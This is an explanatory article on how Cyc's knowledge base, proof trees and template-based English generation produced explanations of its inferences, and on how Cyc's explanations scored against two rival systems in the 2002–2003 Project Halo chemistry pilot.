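# How readable were Cyc's explanations of its own inferences?

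## What is Cyc, and what counts as an explanation in it?

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project to write down common sense in a form a computer can reason with. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the company Cycorp has run it since 1995. Lenat's staff wrote its knowledge base, a store of facts and rules, largely by hand in a logical language called CycL. Its inference engine combines those facts and rules to answer queries. Each answer rests on explicit steps, so Cyc can print the steps in English as an explanation. It is harder to establish whether readers then understand why Cyc gave that answer, partly because much of the evidence comes from the people who built or paid for the system.

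Lenat started from a weakness in the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow field, such as the diagnosis of blood infections. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), an overview by Cycorp staff, gives two examples. One program approved a car loan for an 18-year-old applicant who had supposedly held the same job for twenty years. Another, built to diagnose skin disease, was given a description of a rusty 1969 Chevrolet and diagnosed measles. Both programs applied their rules correctly, but they had no rule that people don't start work before they are born or that cars don't catch diseases. Lenat meant Cyc to supply this missing knowledge as a layer underneath other software.

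Most of this knowledge is too obvious for anyone to publish. A reader of the sentence "President Lincoln was assassinated" takes for granted that Lincoln was not President two months later, and that nobody can assassinate a chair. Lenat concluded that people would have to enter such facts by hand, at least until the system held enough to learn from text. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years of work. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) reported more than 2.2 million facts and rules after roughly 900 person-years. Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, from around 2021, gives more than 25 million. All of these counts come from the project itself.

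### Facts, rules and contexts

A CycL sentence puts a relation first and the things it relates after it, inside brackets. Two facts from lecture slides by Witbrock (2009), then at Cycorp's European branch, look like this once the prefix symbols are gone:

```
(isa BillClinton MaleHuman)
(genls Dog Mammal)
```

The relation *isa* places a thing in a collection, so the top line means that Bill Clinton is a male human. The relation *genls* places one collection inside another, so it can state that all dogs are mammals. Together they let the engine infer that a member of one collection also belongs to any collection that contains it. For example, the engine derives that Rover is a mammal from "Rover is a dog" and "dogs are mammals".

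A rule begins with *implies* and has an if-part and a then-part. Cycorp's *Glossary* gives this one:

```
(implies
  (isa ?BIRD FlightlessBird)
  (behaviorIncapable ?BIRD Flying-FlappingWings doneBy))
```

The question mark shows that ?BIRD is a variable, which can stand for anything. Read piece by piece, the rule means roughly that if a thing is a flightless bird, then it is incapable of being the doer in an act of flying by flapping wings. A person would write that flightless birds can't fly. Cyc translates the bracketed notation into English using generation templates, which are stored instructions for putting one relation into words.

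Cycorp calls any fact or rule in the knowledge base an "assertion". Each assertion has a CycL sentence and a truth value, and belongs to a microtheory, a named context that groups assertions sharing the same assumptions.

Cyc divides its knowledge into microtheories because millions of statements can't all stay consistent with one another. Panton and colleagues give the example of a father who tells a child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires don't exist. Both statements are acceptable because the first is about fiction and the second is about the real world. Cyc keeps such pairs in separate microtheories, each of which only has to be internally consistent. Microtheories also let Cyc attach a shared assumption once instead of repeating it for each statement. For example, one microtheory contains statements such as "Fluorine is a gas", all of which assume ordinary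 temperature and pressure. A proof that uses the fact about fluorine therefore need not include a step about temperature.

Almost everything in the knowledge base is also open to exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is default true, which means it holds unless something overrides it, such as a three-legged dog. An assertion with no exceptions is monotonically true. Because better information can override a default, Cyc collects arguments for and against a conclusion and weighs them, which Cycorp calls argumentation. For example, a rule without exceptions outweighs a default rule, other things being equal. When there are strong arguments on both sides and nothing ranks them, Cycorp writes, the system accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

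### From a query to a proof tree

When a user enters a query, the engine can work backwards from it, looking for rules whose then-part matches what it has to prove. The facts, rules and calculations that support an answer form a branching record called the proof tree. Panton and colleagues use the query "Can the Earth run a marathon?" as an example. The top of their tree is the conclusion that the Earth can't, and below it is a proof of the more general claim that inanimate objects can't run marathons.

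Those two claims come from Cycorp. The other steps, marked "reconstructed" below, are illustrations modeled on the flightless-bird rule, and Cyc's own steps may have differed.

1. The Earth cannot run a marathon. (Cycorp's conclusion.)
2. Supporting step 1: no inanimate object can run a marathon. (Cycorp's general claim.)
3. Also supporting step 1: the Earth is an inanimate object. (Reconstructed.)
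4. Supporting step 3: the Earth is a planet, and all planets are inanimate objects. (Reconstructed.)
5. Supporting step 2: only an animal can run a marathon, and no inanimate object is an animal. (Reconstructed.)

The engine would work down this tree from the top, starting with step 1 as its goal. The general claim in step 2 matches that goal when the Earth replaces the variable, so the engine swaps the goal for the claim's if-part, that the Earth is an inanimate object. Cycorp calls such a swap a transformation. The engine can prove the new goal without another transformation by looking up where planets sit in the hierarchy of collections, and this completes the branch.

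A human reader will probably prefer to read from the bottom up. The Earth is a planet, planets are inanimate, and inanimate things can't run marathons, so the Earth can't. Each inference fits one of two patterns in Cycorp's glossary page *Deduction*. The first concludes Q from "if P then Q" and P. The second, which leads from step 5 to step 2, concludes that P is false from "if P then Q" and the falsity of Q. For example, if a thing can run a marathon then it is an animal, and a rock is not an animal, so a rock can't run a marathon.

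The tree contains only the steps that led to the answer, not the rules that the engine tried without success while searching through millions of assertions. Cycorp's staff have a separate tool, the inference browser, for inspecting the course of an inference, including one that failed to produce an answer. If the knowledge base had also supported a proof that the Earth *can* run a marathon, there would have been two trees, and Cyc would have had to use argumentation to choose between them.

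### Entered and deduced assertions

"The Earth is a planet" and "the Earth is an inanimate object" look alike in a proof tree. Each is a support, meaning a line that another line depends on, but the two may have entered the knowledge base in very different ways.

A person or program may enter an assertion into Cyc directly, in which case its backing is what Cycorp's *Asserted argument* describes as a record of who stated it and when. Cyc may also deduce an assertion, in which case the backing is a list of premises, one of them a rule, from which the assertion follows. Cycorp's *Asserted-argument assertion* points out that an assertion can have both kinds of backing, because someone may enter a fact that Cyc can also derive.

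Cyc also stores conclusions for reuse. Besides the million or so axioms that people had written by 1995, Lenat counted millions more that the system had inferred. So a line that looks like a basic assumption in a printed explanation may itself have been inferred from a whole tree of other statements.

Every branch of an explanation ends, in Cycorp's words, at "what I was told to be true in context C by source X", along with a time. This is useful for an auditor but less useful for someone who wants to know why a conclusion is true, because the last line is a name and a date. Suppose an employee had typed in the claim that inanimate objects can't run marathons. The proof would be one step shorter and just as valid, but it would leave out the part about animals, which is arguably the actual reason.

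Cycorp's staff use "justification" for the bare list of supports behind an answer. From here on, the word means the English account that a system produces from its proof tree, since that is what a user reads.

### Why the builders wanted explanations

People have wanted explanations since the first expert systems, and the rule-based design encourages this. In lecture slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) concede that a programmer can almost always get better performance by building knowledge into specialised procedures. But this makes it harder to isolate the reason for a particular behaviour. With explicit assertions, a user can get an answer such as "because grass is a form of vegetation", and someone who finds a false belief, such as that the sky is yellow, can correct it.

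Cycorp's commercial argument is that users who can inspect the reasoning step by step can audit it, and therefore trust it, and can override the system where they disagree. In *The Cyc System*, an architecture note from the company, Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues (2004) promise "complete explanations", including the names of the people, publications and websites behind them. These are a company's descriptions of its own product, but the same material offers a better argument, based on Cyc's defaults. If nearly every premise has exceptions, even a flawless deduction can end in a false conclusion, and a user who sees only the conclusion has no way to notice.

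### Four meanings of "readable"

A justification can be readable in at least four senses. It can be readable in one sense but not another, so the following sections test each sense separately.

The least demanding standard of readability is that the sentences are grammatical. "The Earth is incapable of being the doer in an act of marathon running" barely meets it, though no English speaker would write that.

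Length can also make an explanation hard to read. The marathon proof above has five steps and is easy to follow, but Cycorp reports that chains of reasoning in deployed applications often run to hundreds or even thousands of steps. Few people would read one to the end, however well it was written. Cycorp's system therefore shows a few key steps and lets the user open up the rest. This means that a justification short enough to follow is usually a selection of the steps that a person or program judged important.

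A justification is faithful if it reports the steps the system actually used. Cyc's justifications are mostly faithful because the proof tree is a record of the reasoning, not an account made up afterwards. But an English explanation can include steps the engine skipped. In an example from Cycorp's own overview, "dogs are at least partly tangible", a dozen *genls* links connect the two collections, by way of canines, mammals and animals. If Cyc has worked out the whole hierarchy in advance, the engine gets from the first collection to the last in a single step. An English account that goes through canines, mammals and animals is true, and more convincing than the single step, but it doesn't describe what the engine did when it answered. Sometimes the record contains no finer detail to report. The Cycorp glossary describes "HL supports", entries from the level at which Cyc stores and processes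 knowledge, and a single one can stand for thousands or millions of separate justifications.

Insight, the most demanding sense, is a user's grasp of why Cyc reached its answer. A user with insight can check the answer, predict the next one and correct a mistake. For example, someone with insight into the marathon proof would expect the same answer for a bridge or the Moon. If the next query were about a two-legged robot that had just finished the course, they would see in advance where Cyc would go wrong and which assertion needed an exception. Another reader could find each of the proof's five lines clear and true without being able to foresee any of this.

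## How did Cyc turn a proof into English?

Cyc's inference engine works entirely in CycL, so every line of a proof starts out as a bracketed formula. Cyc turns each formula into an English sentence using a dictionary and a large set of templates. To explain an answer, it also has to order the sentences for the whole proof and decide which to show.

Cycorp built these abilities up over many years and added some of the features below after the best-known test of Cyc's explanations. In that test, the 2002–2003 pilot of Project Halo, three chemistry professors graded the answers and explanations of Cyc and two rival systems.

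### The lexicon

The dictionary is Cyc's English lexicon, which links words to concepts in the knowledge base. Panton and colleagues print part of the entry for "tree", shown here without the prefix symbols:

```
(denotation Tree-TheWord CountNoun 1 Tree-ThePlant)
(singular Tree-TheWord "tree")
```

The top line links the word, used as a count noun, to the concept of the plant. The number identifies one sense of the word. The bottom line gives the spelling of the singular. Cyc treats the concept, the word and the spelling as three different things because one word can have several meanings, as "bank" does, and usually has several spellings, such as "tree" and "trees".

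The entry for a verb also has to cover the words around it. For "eat", the lexicon has a pattern for sentences with an object, in which the subject performs an eating event and the object is the thing consumed. Another pattern, for sentences like "the dog is eating", leaves out the thing consumed. Cyc can use these links to translate English into CycL and CycL into English.

By 2006 the lexicon covered more than 20,000 single-word forms, 40,000 phrases and over 100,000 proper names. Panton and colleagues cite a 1999 paper about it, so Cyc had a lexicon well before the Halo pilot.

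### A template for termites

Cyc also needs to know how each relation reads in English, and this is what a generation template is for. The example that Panton and colleagues work through is this fact:

```
(hasDiet Termite Wood)
```

The template for *hasDiet* contains four instructions, which Cyc carries out in order:

1. Put the first argument, *Termite*, into words as an indefinite noun phrase (one without "the"). This gives "termites".
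2. Find the adverb that belongs to the word "typical". This gives "typically".
3. Find the form of the verb "eat" that agrees with the subject. "Termites" is plural, so this gives "eat" and not "eats".
4. Put the second argument, *Wood*, into words as an indefinite noun phrase. This gives "wood".

Cyc then joins the pieces into "Termites typically eat wood." The template points to the lexicon's entry for the verb and contains no finished text, so Cyc chooses the verb's form when it builds the sentence. If the subject had been "a termite", the verb would have been "eats". Panton and colleagues say that templates can vary the tense in the same way. A fixed-text template with blanks would need a separate version for each case.

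The word "typically" in the sentence has no counterpart in the formula *(hasDiet Termite Wood)*. Whoever wrote the template added it, presumably because *hasDiet* describes what a kind of animal usually eats. I think most readers would call this a good choice, since they can tell from the adverb that the statement may have exceptions, as most of Cyc's knowledge does.

But it also means that the English for a step depends on a judgment somebody once made about the relation, and every later *hasDiet* sentence repeats that judgment.

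The plural "termites" probably helps too. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, describes Cyc as of mid-2004 and discusses an earlier project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In that project, subject experts without training generally couldn't tell whether a singular statement was about a kind of thing or one member of it. "The termite eats wood" could be about the species or one insect, but "Termites typically eat wood" can only be about the species.

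Templates save a great deal of writing because one template for a relation provides the English for every assertion that uses that relation. In mid-2004 the knowledge base had nearly 15,000 relations, with about 150 assertions for each. Cycorp also built tools that help users add a template when they add a new concept.

The savings grow because an argument can itself be a compound of other CycL terms, as in *(LiquidFn Nitrogen)* or *(BorderBetweenFn Sweden Norway)*. With one template for borders, Cyc can name the border between any two countries, including pairs that nobody has entered. This is compositional generation, in which the English for a compound term comes from templates for its parts.

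### A template for heart valves

Relations with more arguments are harder to put into natural English. A good example comes from a system that Cycorp built with the Cleveland Clinic to answer doctors' questions about patient records, described by Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues (2010), in *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers’ Ad Hoc Queries*. The relation *valveProsthesisTypeImplanted* connects a particular heart operation, a type of artificial valve, and the individual valve that the surgeon put in. In outline, its template looks like this:

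> in the heart valve replacement [operation], [individual valve] is implanted and is a [type of valve]

With an invented operation and serial number, the result would be something like "In the heart valve replacement of 3 March, valve 8841 is implanted and is a Hancock Model 342R." The template helps by moving the type of valve from the middle of the formula to the end of the sentence, but a surgeon would just write that the patient got a Hancock 342R. The sentence is awkward because it has to mention everything in the formula, including both the individual valve and its type.

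The published template makes the "is" in "is implanted" agree with the operation, when it should agree with its subject, the valve. The paper's description of the template matches. The sentence is still correct with one operation and one valve, but with one operation and several valves, the template would presumably produce "the valves is implanted".

Agreement also takes computing time, so the clinical system skips it when first showing a phrase to a user, then works out the correct forms in the background and swaps them in.

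A bigger problem is that several formulas often describe one situation. Suppose a doctor wants to know about heart attacks that followed a valve replacement in 2007. In CycL this takes four clauses: there is a heart attack, there is an aortic valve replacement, the heart attack came after the replacement, and the replacement happened in 2007. A sentence for each clause would be correct but tedious, so for clauses about time the clinical system uses patterns that match the whole group at once. The result Lenat and colleagues give is one sentence instead of four, though no doctor would phrase it this way: "What aortic valve replacements in 2007 occurred before what myocardial infarctions?"

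Cyc also has to choose between "a bird", "the bird" and "it". In "if something is a flightless bird, then it can't fly", "it" refers to no particular bird but makes sense only because of the preceding words. Work from 2009, which Lenat and colleagues cite for their generator, handles this by keeping a record of what the text has already mentioned.

### Terse or precise

Panton and colleagues write that Cyc can paraphrase a formula at two levels: a terse one that may be ambiguous, and a more precise one that may be wordy and stilted. Which one Cyc uses depends on the application.

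In the clinical system, for example, the phrase "patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009", where x and y are medical events, doesn't make clear which event had to happen in 2009. A precise version might read "patients who had x less than 30 days after they had y, where y took place in 2009", but that is nearly twice as long, and this is a simple case.

The choice matters more in a justification than in, say, a table heading, because a reader who misreads an ambiguous step may approve a claim that Cyc never used or reject one that is true. But a page of fully precise sentences is hard to read. Lenat and colleagues found that users had trouble keeping track of time constraints written in English, so the clinical system also draws them as a timeline. In one query, about infections within a month of a valve replacement, three boxes on a timeline replace five confusing lines of text.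 They give no measurements of how much this helped.

Witbrock and colleagues asked lightly trained reviewers to judge 900 sentences that Cyc had generated, partly on whether they were easy to understand. Unclear sentences usually had one of two causes. Sometimes the generator had made a mistake, which a better template could fix. In other cases, the relation stood for an internal or structural notion that people don't normally talk about. A better template won't help much with those, because English has no ordinary way to say what the formula means.

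### From sentences to a whole proof

By mid-2004, according to Witbrock and colleagues, Cyc could generate English both for isolated formulas and "in the context of a proof". David Baxter and four colleagues at Cycorp described a fuller system in *Interactive Natural Language Explanations of Cyc Inferences*, which Cycorp lists among its 2005 publications.

The system starts from the proof tree, which Cyc keeps in memory. An example from the clinical system shows what a tree can hold. A doctor may ask for patients with an enlarged left atrium, one of the chambers of the heart, but the hospital's database only stores the diameter. Cyc has a rule that an adult man's left atrium counts as enlarged if it measures more than 4.2 centimetres. (For women the cutoff is 3.8.) For a man with a measurement of 4.5, the tree would contain:

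- the facts that the patient is an adult man and that his left atrium measures 4.5 centimetres
- the rule with the 4.2 centimetre cutoff
- the calculation that 4.5 is greater than 4.2

If Cyc had to prove the conclusion again in order to explain it, it might find a different proof.

#### Choosing what to show

The tree is usually too long to print in full, so Cyc has to filter it. Baxter's team wrote that Cyc reasons about its own proofs to find the best way to present them. They don't explain in the abstract what makes one presentation better than another.

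Take another example from the clinical system. A doctor asks about patients who received a pericardial aortic valve, a valve made from animal tissue. The database says only that a patient received a "Model9000IDE". Cyc connects the two roughly as follows:

1. The database records that the surgeon implanted a Model 9000IDE in this patient.
2. Every Model 9000IDE is a pericardial aortic valve.
3. To implant an artificial aortic valve in a patient is to replace the patient's aortic valve.
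4. So this patient had an aortic valve replacement with a pericardial valve.

A heart surgeon doesn't need step 3. Step 2 is more useful, because the surgeon could catch the error there if someone had entered the wrong model in Cyc. But both steps are necessary to the proof, and nothing in the logic marks one as obvious and the other as informative. To leave out the right steps, a system needs some information about what its reader already knows.

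Cycorp's later programming tools for Java, with copyright dates from 2015 to 2019, give developers the explanation as a tree. Each line has a setting for whether to show the lines beneath it at the start. A program can display the conclusion, open the recommended branches, and leave the others closed until the reader clicks on them. Other settings let the developer add a summary, include more detail, or print the steps in linear form.

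The logic of a proof determines which claims support which, but not which of two supporting claims should come first, or whether to begin with the conclusion or build up to it. Those choices are a matter of taste. A fact that supports two different branches of the proof tree may also appear in both.

#### Rules are harder to read than facts

A justification mixes facts with rules, and some evidence suggests that people find the rules harder. Witbrock and colleagues report that reviewers got through about four generated facts a minute when they could skip the ones they didn't know. Reviewers judging general rules managed about twenty an hour, so each rule took roughly twelve times as long as a fact. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a program had induced the rules from data and only 7.5% of them were correct as they stood, so the reviewers had many faults to look for.

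The reviewers judged rules more consistently when they saw concrete examples, and they asked for an example whenever the tool offered one. A justification has the advantage of showing each rule with the case Cyc just applied it to. The rule about the 4.2 centimetre cutoff, for instance, is easier to understand next to the example of a patient whose atrium measures 4.5 centimetres.

#### Links to sources

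Whenever possible, the 2005 system also let the reader trace a step to its outside source. In the clinical system, the branches of a proof end in things like sourced medical facts, rules stated by experts, patient records and surgeons' notes from the time of the operation.

A link to a document may not be enough, because a person or program had to turn the document into CycL and may have misunderstood it. For facts gathered from texts, Panton and colleagues describe records that give both the document and whoever interpreted it, so a reader can distinguish errors in the document from errors in interpreting it.

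### Confirming or rejecting a guess

The 2005 system could also explain answers that Cyc hadn't fully proved. If deduction fails, Cyc can use abduction, which fills a gap in the proof with a plausible guess and makes the answer provisional.

In Witbrock and colleagues' example of such a guess, Cyc has stored that someone is an artificial intelligence researcher living in Austin, and it may suggest that this person works for Cycorp. Cyc reaches this hypothesis by abduction, which uses rules in reverse. Working for Cycorp would account for both facts, but this isn't valid deduction, since plenty of such researchers in Austin work elsewhere.

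Now suppose a user asks whether this researcher, call her Dana, has a key to Cycorp's office. The example is invented, but it shows how a guess could enter an explanation:

1. Cyc has a rule that Cycorp's employees have a key.
2. It finds no proof that Dana is an employee.
3. It guesses that she is, because she is an artificial intelligence researcher in Austin.
4. It answers, provisionally, that Dana has a key.
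5. The justification shows the user the claim "Dana works for Cycorp" as a conjecture.
6. The user confirms or denies it.

If the user confirms the claim, the conclusion follows from the rule, but if the user denies it, this proof fails and the answer needs other support. Without the justification, the user would see only "yes", with no sign that the answer depended on one guess about where Dana works.

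This is arguably the best use of a readable proof in Cyc, because the user has to judge only one sentence rather than a whole chain of reasoning. But the user also has to know whether that sentence is true. Witbrock and colleagues write that many of Cyc's guesses were reasonable hypotheses that happened to be false. Reviewers slowed from about four sentences a minute to one when they had to find out whether unfamiliar claims about terrorist organisations were true. A user in a hurry could easily confirm a false guess because it sounds right, and end up with a readable proof of a false conclusion.

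### What existed at the time of the Halo pilot

The dates below are those of published descriptions, so a feature may be somewhat older than its date.

| Feature | Dated description | Relation to the pilot (2002–2003) |
|---|---|---|
| English lexicon | 1999 paper, cited by Panton and colleagues | Before |
| English for the steps of a proof | Mid-2004, in Witbrock and colleagues | In use in some form, since the professors graded it |
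| Guesses through abduction | Mid-2004, in Witbrock and colleagues | Described afterwards |
| Interactive explanations, with source links and guesses to confirm or deny | 2005, by Baxter's team | Described afterwards |
| Choice of terse or precise paraphrase | 2006, in Panton and colleagues | Described afterwards |
| Patterns for groups of clauses, and timelines | 2010, in Lenat and colleagues | After; the clinical project began in 2007 |

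The pilot's grades are therefore not an evaluation of the 2005 system, and we can't assume that the chemistry professors had access to its interactive features.

### Some English for every step

The great advantage of compositional generation is that Cyc can explain a proof nobody foresaw. If the relations in the proof have templates and the concepts have entries in the lexicon, Cyc can produce some English for every step, even when the proof combines facts that different people entered years apart. Changes to the knowledge base also appear in the explanations. If someone corrects the cutoff for an enlarged atrium, the next justification that uses it will contain the new number, and nobody has to rewrite a separate explanation.

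Cyc can also use the same templates for questions and answers. In the clinical system, a user builds a query from English fragments with blanks, which Cyc generates the same way it later generates the justification for the answer. By the time users read a justification, they have already seen some of its odd phrasing.

Because Cyc builds its explanations from templates, nobody has written the text as a whole. Each template has to work in every proof where its relation appears, so its author can't tailor the wording to a particular proof. The sentences are correct but stiff, and there are a lot of them. If each inference adds just a rule and a conclusion, at a dozen words apiece, a proof with a hundred inferences runs to about 2,400 words, not counting the starting facts. Filtering can shorten the text, but it can't add the statement of the main idea that a good teacher would begin with. In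 the Halo pilot, Cyc's explanations scored below those of its rivals, which relied more on explanations that people had written for the kind of problem at hand.

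## How did the Halo chemistry trial grade the explanations?

Project Halo was an attempt to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge, answer new questions about it and explain its answers. Vulcan, the Seattle investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid for the project. As a first step, it hired three teams in 2002 for a six-month chemistry pilot to find out how good existing reasoning systems were. Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise each supplied a team. SRI International, a research institute in California, led the third, with partners at the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing.

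Vulcan required each system to explain its answers in English, and outside experts marked the explanations separately from the answers. The marks are therefore independent of Cycorp, although the accounts of them come from Vulcan and the teams it paid.

### Seventy pages in four months

Vulcan chose about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, covering stoichiometry (calculating the amounts of substances in a reaction), reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. These topics are part of Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a high school course that can earn American students college credit. They require long chains of reasoning and, by one count, involve nearly 100 different chemical laws, but they don't depend on interpreting diagrams or reasoning about uncertain facts.

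The teams received the pages and 50 sample questions, and had four months to write the chemistry in their formal languages. Vulcan thought this was long enough to cover the material but too short for a team to rebuild its system around the task. It also privately intended the exam to be hard enough to expose the systems' weaknesses.

Cycorp built its entry, OpenHalo, from OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc with 6,000 concepts. For the pilot, Cycorp's staff added 1,000 new concepts and another 8,000 from the full knowledge base, many of which were part of Cyc's system for generating English. So the pilot tested Cyc's compositional generation, but with only part of Cyc's knowledge.

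At the end of the four months, Vulcan put the systems on identical servers, where the teams could no longer change them, and only then released the exam. It had 100 new questions in the style of the AP exam. A chemistry professor with long experience of AP tests wrote them, according to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a web page by SRI's university partners.

### Translating the questions

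None of the systems had to read English, because the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their systems' formal languages. While translating, the teams could have done some of the chemistry themselves. To prevent this, a committee of participants compared each translation with the original. A translation broke the rules if a hypothetical student fluent in both English and the formal language could infer something from it that didn't follow from the English.

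In *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry*, Ontoprise's team (Angele, Moench and colleagues, 2003) describe a translation that raised concern. Question 12 said that methane "reacts with oxygen", and Ontoprise's translator wrote that the methane burned. This is a natural reading, but recognising the reaction as combustion was arguably part of what the question tested.

The way a question was translated could also affect the explanation. Ontoprise's team translated a question about the pH of hydrochloric acid in two ways. Its system gave the same correct answer both times, but only one justification referred the reader to the textbook's table of strong acids. Ontoprise was the only team to try this, and only for two questions, so we don't know how much Cyc's explanations depended on how Cycorp translated the questions.

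*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) lists the hand translation among the pilot's main limits, because it avoided the problem of how an ordinary user would ask such a system a question.

Vulcan's staff then ran the exam. Ontoprise's system finished in about two hours and SRI's in about five. Cycorp's took more than twelve, partly because a memory leak crashed the server. After a restart, the system ran until the evaluation time ended. An improved version later needed about 27 hours for the same exam, so Cyc may have lost some points in the original run because it didn't get to every question.

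### One point for the answer, one for the explanation

The exam had three sections:

- 50 multiple-choice questions
- 25 detailed-answer questions, mostly calculations, with 80 separately graded parts
- 25 free-form questions about concepts, with 38 separately graded parts

This makes 168 gradable parts. UT-Austin's page lists 169, probably because it includes one part that the graders left out of their totals as beyond the syllabus. The free-form section was designed to be the hardest, and some of its questions required a little common sense as well as chemistry.

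*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, by SRI's team (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004), describes the marking scheme. Each of three graders gave each of the 168 parts a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the correctness of the answer, and a separate score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the explanation, called the justification score. A perfect system would therefore get 336 points from each grader, or 1,008 in total.

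Three chemistry professors graded the explanations independently, using printed copies. For every part, the printout contained the question, the system's answer and its justification. The system had to justify even multiple-choice answers, which students taking the AP exam don't have to do.

One of the multiple-choice questions was about sodium azide, a compound that breaks down to inflate a car's air bag. It asked what the products are. SRI's system printed an explanation of about ten lines, which Barker and colleagues present as representative of its output. In substance, it went like this:

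1. The oxidation state of sodium, a number chemists use to keep track of electrons, changes from 1 to 0 in the reaction.
2. So this is an oxidation-reduction reaction, one in which electrons move between atoms.
3. Sodium azide is a binary ionic compound, and heating such a compound causes a particular type of decomposition.
4. This type of decomposition generally breaks the compound down into its elements.
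5. So the products are sodium and nitrogen gas, which is option (d).

The professors graded explanations like this one by the standards of an AP exam. Under the guidelines, explanations were supposed to be clear, concise and in a style suitable for the exam, so a correct explanation could lose points just for being long. In its press release about the results, Vulcan (2003) also named concision and coherence as the test of an explanation.

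The justification score therefore mixes several kinds of readability, since it depends on whether the sentences make sense, whether the chemistry is right and whether the text is short enough. It doesn't measure whether a justification is faithful, because the professors had the printed text but not the proof tree. It also doesn't measure insight directly, because nobody asked the graders to predict a system's next answer or find the faulty rule behind a wrong one, and as chemistry professors they could judge most answers without any explanation.

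### Cyc came last on both marks

Barker and colleagues give the overall percentages. The points in the last column are these percentages converted to the 1,008-point scale, so the figures for Ontoprise and Cycorp could be off by about five points.

| System | Correctness | Justification | Points out of 1,008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | about 428 |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | about 383 |
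| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | about 307 |

Vulcan announced that all three systems had performed "strikingly and surprisingly well", which is a fair description of the correctness of their answers. Barker and colleagues equate SRI's score of 49% with a 3 on the AP exam's five-point scale, enough for credit at many universities, though they call the comparison approximate because the pilot covered only part of the syllabus. The explanations scored much lower. The best system earned little more than a third of the available points for them, and Cyc earned less than a quarter.

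SRI's results are also available by section and grader. Each cell in this table gives the points for correctness, then the points for explanation:

| Section (maximum for each mark) | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (50) | 35 / 23.5 | 35 / 26 | 35 / 27 | 35 / 25.5 |
| Detailed answer (80) | 37 / 24.5 | 33 / 26 | 30 / 31 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Free form (38) | 14.5 / 9 | 13 / 6 | 12 / 10 | 13.2 / 8.3 |
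| Total (168) | 86.5 / 57 | 81 / 58 | 77 / 68 | 81.5 / 61 |

Vulcan put the same details for Cycorp and Ontoprise on the project's website, along with the graders' comments. But RRID, a registry of research resources, recorded Project Halo as no longer in service in July 2025. In print, the other two teams' results by section appear as bar charts without exact values, which the participants described in words:

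| Section | Correctness | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%, Cycorp slightly above 50% | SRI best, Cycorp hardest to understand |
| Detailed answer | Cycorp slightly ahead | No ranking given |
| Free form | SRI clearly ahead | SRI clearly ahead |

Cyc led in the detailed-answer section, which shows that the system was competent at chemistry. It did worse in the multiple-choice section, partly because it sometimes gave more than one letter and got no credit for those answers.

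We can also roughly estimate Cyc's free-form score. An overall mark of 37% is about 62 points from an average grader, and Cyc got about 26 of these for multiple choice. If it at least matched SRI's 33 points for detailed answers, it got only about 3 of the 38 free-form points. This estimate could be several points too low, since "slightly ahead" may not have been true for every grader. But Cyc clearly did badly in the section where common sense was supposed to help, and the participants wrote that this surprised them.

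### Correcting for wrong answers

The justification mark depended partly on whether the answer was correct. A system that gave no answer also gave no justification, so it got zero for both. A wrong answer usually lost both points too, because the graders rarely rewarded a good explanation of a wrong answer, according to Barker and colleagues. Cyc's 24% for justification is therefore low partly because it answered only 37% correctly.

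A rough way to correct for this is to divide the justification share by the correctness share. If wrong answers never earned explanation points, the result would be the average quality of the explanations for correct answers:

| System | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 36 ÷ 49 | 73% |
| Ontoprise | 32 ÷ 44 | 73% |
| Cycorp | 24 ÷ 37 | 65% |

By this measure, Cyc's explanations were still the worst, but by much less. Cyc's justification score was two-thirds of SRI's before the correction and almost nine-tenths after it.

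Cyc got about 40 explanation points from an average grader, and SRI's system got 61. If Cyc had answered as many parts correctly as SRI's system and still earned explanation points at its own rate of 65%, it would have got about 53. So more than half of the gap in justification scores seems to come from Cyc's wrong or missing answers, and the rest from the explanations themselves.

The correction is crude, partly because wrong answers sometimes earned explanation points. In the detailed-answer section, Grader 3 gave SRI's system 31 points for explanation and 30 for correctness, so dividing one by the other gives an impossible 103%. Rounding also affects the results. SRI's exact points give 75% rather than 73%, and Cyc's result could be anywhere from about 63% to 67%.

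The systems also answered different questions correctly, and some kinds of answer are harder to explain. SRI's result was 82% for detailed answers, 73% for multiple choice and 63% for free form. Cyc seems to have got a larger share of its correct answers from the detailed-answer section, where SRI's explanations did best. If so, the correction makes Cyc's explanations look slightly better than they were.

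Systems could also lose explanation points for different reasons. Ontoprise's system answered multiple-choice question 19 correctly, but Angele and colleagues report that a typo in one of its explanation rules kept the explanation from appearing. Such a typo is easy to fix. Cyc, by contrast, produced an explanation for every question it answered correctly, and the graders seldom found errors in them. It still lost about a third of the explanation points on those questions, so most of that loss must have been for how it presented the reasoning.

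### The graders disagreed about explanations

All three professors gave SRI's system 35 points for its multiple-choice answers, as expected, since a letter is either right or wrong. But their scores for its explanations of those answers ranged from 23.5 to 27. They disagreed even more about the other two systems' explanations in this section.

In SRI's totals, Grader 3 gave the fewest points of the three for correctness (77) and the most for explanations (68), while Grader 1 gave the most for correctness (86.5) and the fewest for explanations (57). UT-Austin's description of some of the grading as "easy" and some as "hard" simplifies this pattern. The explanation total was 66% of the correctness total for Grader 1, 72% for Grader 2 and 88% for Grader 3, although all three graded the same printouts. That 22-percentage-point range is much larger than the 8 points between Cyc and its rivals.

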